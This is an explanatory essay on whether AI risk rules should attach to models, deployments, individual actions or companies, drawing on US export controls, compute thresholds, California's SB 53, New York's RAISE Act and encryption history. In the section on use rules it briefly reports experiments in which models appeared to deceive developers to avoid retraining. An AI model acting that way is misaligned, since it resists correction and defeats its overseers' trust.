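# Should AI Risk Rules Attach to Models, Deployments or Individual Actions? Evidence from Export Controls

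## The question and the export-control tools used to answer it

Every rule on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) needs a trigger, called its attachment point. A legislature can write a duty that begins when a company trains a model above a certain size, when a firm offers a model to hospitals, or when a model gives a particular kind of answer. Lawmakers have only a few years' practice in choosing attachment points for AI, but decades of practice in export control, the law governments use to decide which goods, software and know-how may go to foreigners. Some export rules depend on what a thing is, some on what the recipient will do with it, and some on a single act of disclosure. In 2025 and 2026 the United States began to apply several of them to AI itself.

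A rule's attachment point is separate from who has to comply and when compliance is checked. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attaches to a use. This rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, requires a licence when advanced chips go into a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The exporter must get the licence before shipping the chips. If the data centre takes on such customers only later, the trigger is the same, but the check happens then and the data centre's owner or operator must get the licence.

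AI rules mix these matters in the same way. The European Union's AI Act has a model trigger, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). Yet Sun, Parker and colleagues note in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that the EU's code of practice lists input and output filters among the ways to meet those duties. Because a filter works on one answer at a time, someone who looked only at the filters would mistake this for a rule about answers. One trigger can also create duties for two parties at different times. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers of the Act's high-risk systems must go through safety procedures before anyone uses the system, and users must then keep logs and stop if risks appear.

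### Models, deployments and actions

A model is the trained system before anyone applies it to a particular use. It consists of an architecture and weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has both and enough computing power can run a copy. A deployment is a model as a firm offers it in a product or service, for particular users and uses. An action is a single event in use, such as one answer, one transaction or one tool call, in which a model operates another piece of software.

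Telling a model from a deployment is hard. Sun and colleagues searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", a system being roughly what a firm deploys. They found 83 definitions of systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most official wording goes back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a representation of the world outside the system. By 2024 a single OECD document described a model variously as a component of a system, a representation and an input-output function. The OECD was writing guidance and deliberately left liability aside, but the EU then built on its wording in a binding law that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

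Sun and colleagues' remedy is a two-part test. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, because parameters alone cannot compute anything. Weights pass the test, and so does an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a firm attaches to a finished model to specialise it. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm puts in front of every conversation, fails, and so does a database from which the product looks up documents. The paper is less clear about safety filters. Its table of components lets a filter with trained parameters count as part of the model in some cases, while its discussion of EU law treats output filters as parts of the system. This uncertainty matters because the filter is often what stops a harmful answer from a capable model.

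Companies make it even harder to distinguish a model from the product built around it by selling both together as "a model". OpenAI called its safety document for GPT-3 a model card and the one for GPT-4 a system card. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product.

Courts and regulators have already had to choose where rules attach. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could produce such text anyway, but the court looked at how they had written the system prompt and set the safety constraints. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user controls, but the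 company did not say publicly whether it had removed the data from what the model had learned. The order applied to the deployment, although part of the complaint concerned the model. The Shanghai court did not need an agreed definition because it could examine what the developers had already done, which a regulator assigning duties in advance cannot do.

Legislation can also deliberately link the two levels. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Deployment can therefore trigger duties that attach to the model. Other laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that their main transparency duties therefore do not cover a model that a developer uses only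 in-house.

There is also no clear boundary between a modified model and a new one. EU guidance suggests that a modified model may count as new if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Sun and colleagues note that far less additional training can change a model's behaviour substantially, enough to bypass its safeguards.

### How export control works

A licence is a government's permission for a transfer that the law would otherwise forbid. In the United States, the rules for civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything located in the United States and items of US origin wherever they are, with exceptions that include most published software and technology.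 Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The rules still apply after an item leaves the country. Sending it on to another country is a re-export, and changing its user or use within the same foreign country is a transfer that may need its own licence. BIS officials may make checks abroad before granting a licence and may verify after shipment where the goods went.

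An item list names goods, software and technology by their technical properties. Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and an exporter must first find out whether a product fits an entry. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are labelled EAR99. Dave Aitel, founder of the security firm Immunity, argued in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* (2020) that a good entry contains a number, so that a chip made at 15 nanometres, for example, may be exported and one made at 7 may not. He was criticizing a January 2020 entry for software that trains a neural network to find objects in aerial images. The entry lists four features and no numbers, and he thought three of the four would describe almost any work in machine learning. The entry would not cover the same software applied to medical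 images.

End-use controls require a licence because of what someone will do with an item, and end-user controls because of who will receive it. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), classes the remote-access rule of November 2026 as an end-use control. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so whether the same chips need a licence can depend on the work they do. For end users, BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A listed party can try to buy through a subsidiary, and in September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed parties. It then suspended that rule, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027.

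A catch-all clause covers items that are not on any control list. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI lists the usual targets: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Under the EAR, the exporter's duty usually depends on knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability and which BIS can infer from warning signs the exporter ignored. BIS can also provide that knowledge by sending a company a non-public notice, called an "is-informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, and discusses the same power as the likely basis for the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's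 models.

A deemed export is a disclosure inside the United States that the EAR treat as an export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague there, or explains it aloud, the disclosure counts as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country, and the rule comes up mostly in employment. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or object code, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches its users. Universities, research institutes, and medical and computer firms typically hold these licences, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

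### Matching the tools to AI rules

Each of these tools has a rough counterpart in AI regulation.

| Export-control tool | What triggers the duty | AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item list | The item's technical properties | A model rule, such as duties above a training-compute threshold | A chip keeps its specification; a little further training can change how a model behaves |
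| End-use and end-user controls | The planned use, or the recipient | A deployment rule, such as duties for offering a model to certain customers or for certain work | A chip exporter can name its buyer; a hosted model may serve strangers through other firms' apps |
| Catch-all clause | Knowledge of a forbidden use, or a government notice | A duty to act on signs of misuse, or an order to one company | Export law's forbidden uses are few and mostly military; the misuses of AI are many |
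| Deemed export | One release of technology or source code to a foreign person | An action rule, covering a single answer or tool call | Nationality decides the export case; in an AI case the content of the answer usually matters more |

The United States has tried the approach in the top row on AI directly. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the congressional auditor GAO. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the entry for model weights set a threshold of 10^26 operations and excluded models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

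The bottom row contains hardly any AI law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six AI regimes on how far they govern each layer of a system. Models average 2.3 and actions 0.8, and none of the six requires anyone to authorise an individual action. The regimes reach actions only indirectly, through a deployer's general duties, a requirement for a stop button, and trading controls in finance. Deemed exports are therefore more useful as evidence about a kind of rule that AI regulators have not yet written than as a parallel to existing AI rules.

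A larger mismatch affects every row, because export law is about transfers to foreigners. When one American sends controlled software to another inside the United States, the transfer is expressly not an export under the EAR. AI safety rules also have to deal with a citizen who defrauds a neighbour, and with accidents, such as an AI agent that deletes a company's records because it misread an instruction. The accident involves no forbidden recipient or purpose, so an end-user list or a knowledge test would not help. The export record can show how well officials find a described thing, learn of a use or detect an act of disclosure, but it offers very little evidence on how to make a lawful product less likely to fail.

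### A running example and four tests

Suppose a developer trains a model and runs it on its own servers. Another firm sells a coding assistant, an app that passes its customers' requests to the model and shows them the replies. One customer uses the app to help him break into a clinic's computer system, but never says so. Over an afternoon, he asks what a certain error message reveals, how to list the services a machine exposes, and why a script he pasted in keeps failing.

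- Under a model rule, the regulator sees a model that does or does not meet a technical description, and sees it before this customer ever signs up.
- Under a deployment rule, the regulator sees a coding assistant on sale to the public, with whatever customer checks and filters the two firms have set up.
- Under an action rule, the regulator sees separate requests and replies, most of which an honest system administrator could also have produced.

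Traditional export law would cover even less. If the customer is an American in the United States, there is no export. If he is abroad, two older BIS opinions weigh against applying the law. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the software industry group BSA, 2023). In 2014 it confirmed that letting someone use controlled software in the cloud, without downloading it, does not export the software to that person (reported by the lawyer Thomas DeButts, 2014). The remote-access rule of November 2026 regulates cloud use differently, through a licence requirement on the chips in the data centre. But it is aimed at large volumes of computing power, and one man with a coding assistant uses very little.

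Four tests help to compare rules with different attachment points. The first is coverage, meaning how much of the harm a rule reaches and how much harmless activity it also catches. A rule can miss harm and catch harmless activity at the same time, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that the AI Act does both by relying on prescribed processes. In the coding-assistant example, the Act's duties on deployers of high-risk systems would help little even if they applied. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that these duties target narrow forms of misuse and do not require deployers to anticipate new malicious uses.

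Ease of evasion means how little money or effort someone needs to get the same result while staying outside the rule. One way to evade a rule is to rent the controlled item. BIS (2026) said its remote-access rule was meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Another way is decomposition, which means splitting a controlled item, order or task into parts that each fall outside the rule, as the customer does with his harmless-looking questions. The usual answer is an aggregation rule, which counts the parts together against a threshold. That works only if somebody has all the parts, and a customer can prevent any single app firm from having them all by spreading his questions over several apps.

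The administrative burden includes work by companies as well as the regulator. BIS estimates that its standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes. The remote-access rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which is harder to measure. The number of decisions matters as much as the work each one requires. A developer may release a few models a year, while its model answers the coding assistant's customers all day.

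Enforceability depends on whether an official can find a breach and prove it. Sun and colleagues ask that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities and courts can apply it without deep technical expertise. Chips meet that standard well because an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. Software and technology mostly travel as data, and Brockmann warns that these transfers are much harder for national authorities to see, so they have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics. In the clinic break-in, proof would have to come from logs split between the developer and the app firm, and neither will have kept its logs unless a rule or its own caution led it to.

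## The case for each level: model, use, conduct or company

A legislature could respond to the clinic break-in with four kinds of rule. A model rule would give the developer duties because of the model it trained. A use rule, which attaches to a deployment, would give the app firm duties because it sells a coding assistant to the public. A conduct rule would punish the customer for breaking into a computer. A company rule would regulate the developer because it is a large AI company, whatever it trains. A conduct rule is easy to confuse with an action rule, which attaches to each reply the model gave the customer rather than to what he did to the clinic.

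### Model rules

Very few firms can train the most capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that there are five to ten in the United States, with costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator that supervises those firms can leave everyone else free to use their products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, expected rules on use to lead to checks on everybody's use of everything. He thought a developer could handle a rule on the technology on its own.

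Model rules also let a regulator act early. Some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, may arise in training, before anyone uses the model, and users have little chance of finding them. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, that certain extreme risks come irreducibly from the model. He added that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so a regulator who addressed them one at a time would always be behind.

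Critics answer that nobody can judge a model's safety by looking at the model alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) points out that a certificate issued before release would have to anticipate every context the system will operate in and every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet. The essay proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. This is a good argument against a one-off certificate, but a law can use the model to decide who has duties and then require monitoring for as long as the model is in service. And if a dangerous tendency arises in training, somebody has to look for it before release.

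### Training compute as the trigger

A model rule must specify which models it covers, and most drafters have chosen to do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, explain that compute is appealing because capabilities tend to rise with it and developers can measure it. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply. Parameter count and dataset size are objective too, but they track performance less closely.

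Compute is still an indirect measure of the risk legislators care about, since it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause catastrophes. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

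Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because ordinary models cross it as computing gets cheaper and capable models can stay below it as algorithms improve. Bullock and colleagues compare several fixes that drafters have tried.

| Text | Compute test | Additional test | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, since rescinded), interim definition | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Compute alone decides |
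| SB 1047, version of May 2024 | Over 10^26 | Performance comparable to that of a 10^26 model from 2024 | Either is enough, so efficient models come in |
| SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Both are necessary, so cheap models drop out |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 creates a presumption | High-impact capabilities, or a decision by the European Commission | Compute is enough but not necessary |

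None of these repairs deals directly with reasoning at run time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. On many tasks such a model does better the longer it works, so its ability depends partly on the computing power used after training, when it answers a question. A model of this kind trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside a rule with a 10^26 threshold whether it works on each problem for a second or a day, though the difference in results on hard mathematics could be large.

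Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1. It beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. They also cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's claim that reasoning was comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Developers can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one job, and a training threshold would apply to each one separately.

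Part of this criticism depends on what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" for the work done before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other later stages. Those later stages once took about 1 percent of a model's training budget, but by 2025 observers estimated 10 to 20 percent. A law can count them, as California's SB 53 now does. Run-time compute is harder to include because it grows with the number of customers as well as the difficulty of their questions, so a weak but popular model could cross the threshold on traffic alone. If models begin to learn continuously while in use, it will also become harder to distinguish training from running.

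Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to help the regulator find the right firms. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made this case for using compute to pick out the leading labs for oversight. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute a screen and wants regulators to pair it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on later training, and attention to how widely a model is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful new models will probably exceed any threshold set today, so their worry is about the many unremarkable models that will exceed it too. How much that matters depends on what the law requires. An overbroad screen creates some extra paperwork if firms only have to publish a report, but it delays harmless models if they need a licence.

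A legislature could regulate models that show dangerous capabilities instead of relying on a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would reward developers for not looking for those capabilities. It would also require agreement at the outset on which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, which is one of the main things they want early regulation to establish.

### Use rules

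A developer often cannot tell what a customer intends. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of a request for help with a product review, which may look the same whether it comes from a real buyer or a spammer. The developer of a model with downloadable weights has no control over either user. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators, who also cannot guarantee that their products will be used harmlessly. He argues that if the law made developers liable for harmful use, only big companies with legal departments could afford to make general tools. He would instead regulate applications in high-risk areas such as health care and criminal justice.

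AI-Radar argues for regulating deployments because copying a model costs almost nothing once its weights are public, so licences for models burden the companies that comply while others get around them. It proposes duties that increase with a deployment's risk, starting with transparency for ordinary consumer chat. American health-privacy law is a precedent. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* credits it with shaping how AI tools handle patient data, even though Congress wrote it before such tools were common.

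The argument from copying applies only to models whose weights anyone can download. It gives no reason to leave closed models unregulated or to skip checks before weights are released. It also counts against use rules, because a criminal with a downloaded copy is no more likely to file a risk assessment than to apply for a licence.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use rules can be more burdensome than their reputation suggests. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and most business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system made decisions that materially affected someone's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill's definition of a decision included small steps toward a larger one, so a business that advertised a vacancy on social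 media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a language model to help with the job description might have needed one too. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

A defender of use rules can reply that this was bad drafting. A narrower bill could cover only the final decision on a loan or an insurance claim, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable there. Their other objection is harder to fix by redrafting. A hospital can supervise how its staff use a model, but it has no way to discover that the model learned in training to deceive the people it works for, and the staff may be among those deceived.

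The strength of that objection depends on unsettled evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid being retrained, but they acknowledge a dispute over whether such results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Someone who thinks the results do not can accept use rules for longer.

### Conduct rules

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Ball distinguished between regulating uses and regulating conduct. During the launch demonstration, a researcher had pointed his phone's camera at his face and asked the model to guess his mood. The EU's AI Act forbids the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In Hyperdimensional, Ball asked whether ChatGPT had therefore become unlawful in European offices and classrooms. A colleague may lawfully guess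 someone's mood from their face, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid a machine from doing the same.

Ball himself prefers laws that are neutral about technology. Murder, theft and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal used, and the standards behind them change slowly. A legislature that regulates uses, by contrast, must think about every application of a fast-changing technology. He thinks legislators should amend existing law where it is too burdensome or misses a new kind of crime that AI makes possible.

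People often confuse use rules with conduct rules. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer and has no separate regime for making hammers. That is an argument for conduct rules, though the title calls for use rules. Fake reviews are similar, because a review is fake whether a person or a model wrote it. Two people who both say "regulate use" may therefore disagree about a bill like HB 1709, which required paperwork from businesses that had harmed nobody.

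The comparison with a colleague's glance leaves out scale. A manager can watch a few faces for part of the day, while software could score every employee every minute, and a legislature may reasonably treat these as different acts. A conduct rule could forbid constant emotional surveillance by any means. But its drafters would have to describe this new wrong in general terms, which takes some of the foresight that Ball finds unrealistic in use rules.

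Timing is a bigger difficulty, because conduct law mostly works by threatening punishment after the event. The man who broke into the clinic has committed a crime under any sensible computer-misuse law, and nobody has to decide which of his questions crossed a line to apply a conduct rule. But the police have to find him first. For an attack that kills thousands of people, a prosecution afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. There may also be no human offender if an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

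Advocates of conduct rules can point to negligence law, which already requires companies to take reasonable care and so gives developers a reason to prevent harm. That helps most where a court can say what reasonable care was, and new AI systems have little settled practice to judge by. Hammond replied to Ball in a comment under the post that he too found the EU's approach far too broad, but that a preference for conduct rules did not answer his own case for singling out the leading labs for oversight. A government can punish fraud and still want to know what those labs are building. Ball later took up that problem in work with Ketan Ramakrishnan.

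### Company rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large AI developers as companies, roughly as the United States regulates banks and insurers. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because their products change constantly and depend on how the firm runs them. They argue that a drug that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so the law can approve drugs one at a time, but a bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail.

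One argument for regulating companies is that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or it might hire a saboteur. It might also connect two models that are fairly safe separately: a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weak model trained on hazardous biological data. A rule with a compute threshold could miss the weaker model.

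Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine tests. They also discuss a hybrid in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than $100 million in compute, brings the whole company under supervision. A spending test spares small firms, and they expect it to need fewer updates than a technical test and to be easier for generalist legislators to follow.

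Under a company rule, it matters much less when a modified model counts as a new one. However the firm draws the boundaries between its models, the law can require it to report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or running, and again before any decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Drafters still have to define which research counts towards the $1 billion. The sample text does this by describing models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level, but two accountants could disagree about which projects fit that description.

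A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well below any threshold. They say company rules would then still be necessary for the most advanced work but might not be enough. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

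That concession means company rules are mainly useful for monitoring the firms where new dangers are likely to appear first. They are much less useful against the man in the clinic example, who may be using last year's model through a small firm's app.

Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for rules at the other levels. A company regime can include duties about particular models, such as a requirement to publish how each one should behave. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not address narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and they accept that some uses may need their own rules. Finance already combines the supervision of banks with consumer-protection law.

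### What the EU, California and New York chose

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, regulates both uses and models. It bans some practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and puts duties on a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. A separate tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", where the presumption at 10^25 operations applies. Bullock and colleagues list the number of users, which is a fact about deployment, among the criteria by which the Commission may designate a model for this tier. In the coding assistant example, the app firm does not have the high-risk duties, because selling help with code is not in itself a high-risk use, but the developer has extra duties if its model is in the systemic-risk tier.

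California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, combines a model test with a company test. According to DLA Piper (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained one or started to is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

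The duties increase with the tier. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use about every three months. A large developer's duties therefore depend on both its model and its revenue, and some of them concern how the company runs itself.

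Revenue is a different measure from the research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Their sample trigger would cover a new laboratory that spent $2 billion of its investors' money in a year while earning almost nothing. Under SB 53, that laboratory would have only the basic duties, unless it had an affiliate with large revenue. A very rich company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the statute. The legislature acknowledged part of this gap by finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

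Conduct also appears in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 thus uses categories from criminal law to define what a company should prevent. This partly addresses the lack of a human offender to whom conduct rules could apply, but only for disasters.

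New York adopted nearly the same test. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer by compute, but an amendment substituted California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The 10^26 threshold for frontier models remains. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

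New York goes further towards a company rule in one respect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. This is closer to registration than to licensing, since the company identifies itself but does not need the state to approve a model. The Act also requires the developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

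### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government chose a different kind of model trigger, based on cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified process for testing these capabilities in AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer such models for government review for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

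A capability test avoids the problem that run-time reasoning creates for compute thresholds. If officials let a small model work on a problem for a day and it finds a way into a secure network, they can count that result however much compute its training used. But the order left the term undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considered the definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

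The White House completed a framework in August 2026 and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it clearly defines neither of the last two conditions. Excluding open models makes coverage depend partly on how a developer releases a model, which adds a deployment test to a model test. It also leaves out the models for which review before release would matter most, because nobody can recall them afterwards. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to the public.

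The fourth section of the same order is a conduct rule. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It covers them whether or not they used a covered model, so it is the only part of the order that would apply to the man who attacked the clinic.

The review is formally voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers no longer have a real choice, because the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order. If the think tank is right, the secret definition matters much more than it would if companies could decline the review.

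SB 53 offers criteria for judging such a definition. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three, even if it measures the wrong thing. A classified benchmark may be a better measure, but a developer has to ask the government for the result and outsiders cannot check it. De Mooy thinks a government can protect its secrets and still give notice. For decades, export-control rules have included published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

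## Lists of controlled items and rules on models

The Commerce Control List, the US list of export-controlled items, is the part of export law closest to a rule on models. Officials have added encryption, hacking tools, AI chips and, briefly, AI models to it.

### How a list entry works

The entry for advanced AI chips is ECCN 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories numbered 0 to 9. The letter shows the product group: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop, make or use something. The last three digits identify the entry within its group. Each entry lists the technical parameters, the government's reasons for control and the licence exceptions an exporter may be able to use. Notes add or remove particular products.

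If a product fits the parameters, the exporter looks up the reasons for control on a chart of countries to see which destinations need a licence. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought buyers there were too likely to pass them on. A licence exception is a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. If no exception applies, BIS considers an application case by case or starts from a presumption of approval or denial.

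An entry full of numbers can still leave room for judgement. The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes two licence exceptions that exclude the most powerful chips if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. A gaming chip with the same performance can qualify for them. The list therefore includes a small test of intended use, based partly on how the maker markets the chip.

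The EAR's exclusion for published software and technology covers most material that someone has made available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, including journal articles and most code on open websites. Because of the exclusion, officials don't license ordinary scientific speech or try to control what everyone already has. It doesn't apply to physical goods, so a company can publish a chip's design but still needs a licence to export the chip. Model weights are a file, so their developer can publish them in full.

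### Encryption

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption as a munition but made it easy to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, so companies knew exactly what they could sell. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreign customers a 40-bit version.

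The 40-bit limit soon became outdated. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape key in about eight days, using spare computing time on other people's workstations. At the end of 1996 the government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and began to allow 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way to recover customers' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. Meanwhile, foreign firms were selling stronger products than American firms could export. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the limit for retail products. Companies could then sell them to most of the world with any key length after a one-time technical review.

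Published code had already weakened the control. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export the book *Applied Cryptography* but needed a licence for a disk containing source code printed in it. The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over, so published encryption code was still controlled in electronic form, although other published software was generally exempt. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a complete copy of PGP, a controlled email encryption program, by scanning source code that had been exported on paper.

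The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, and in 1995 he sued for the right to publish it without a licence. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding on applications, and that applicants could not challenge decisions in court. The court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the licensing system.

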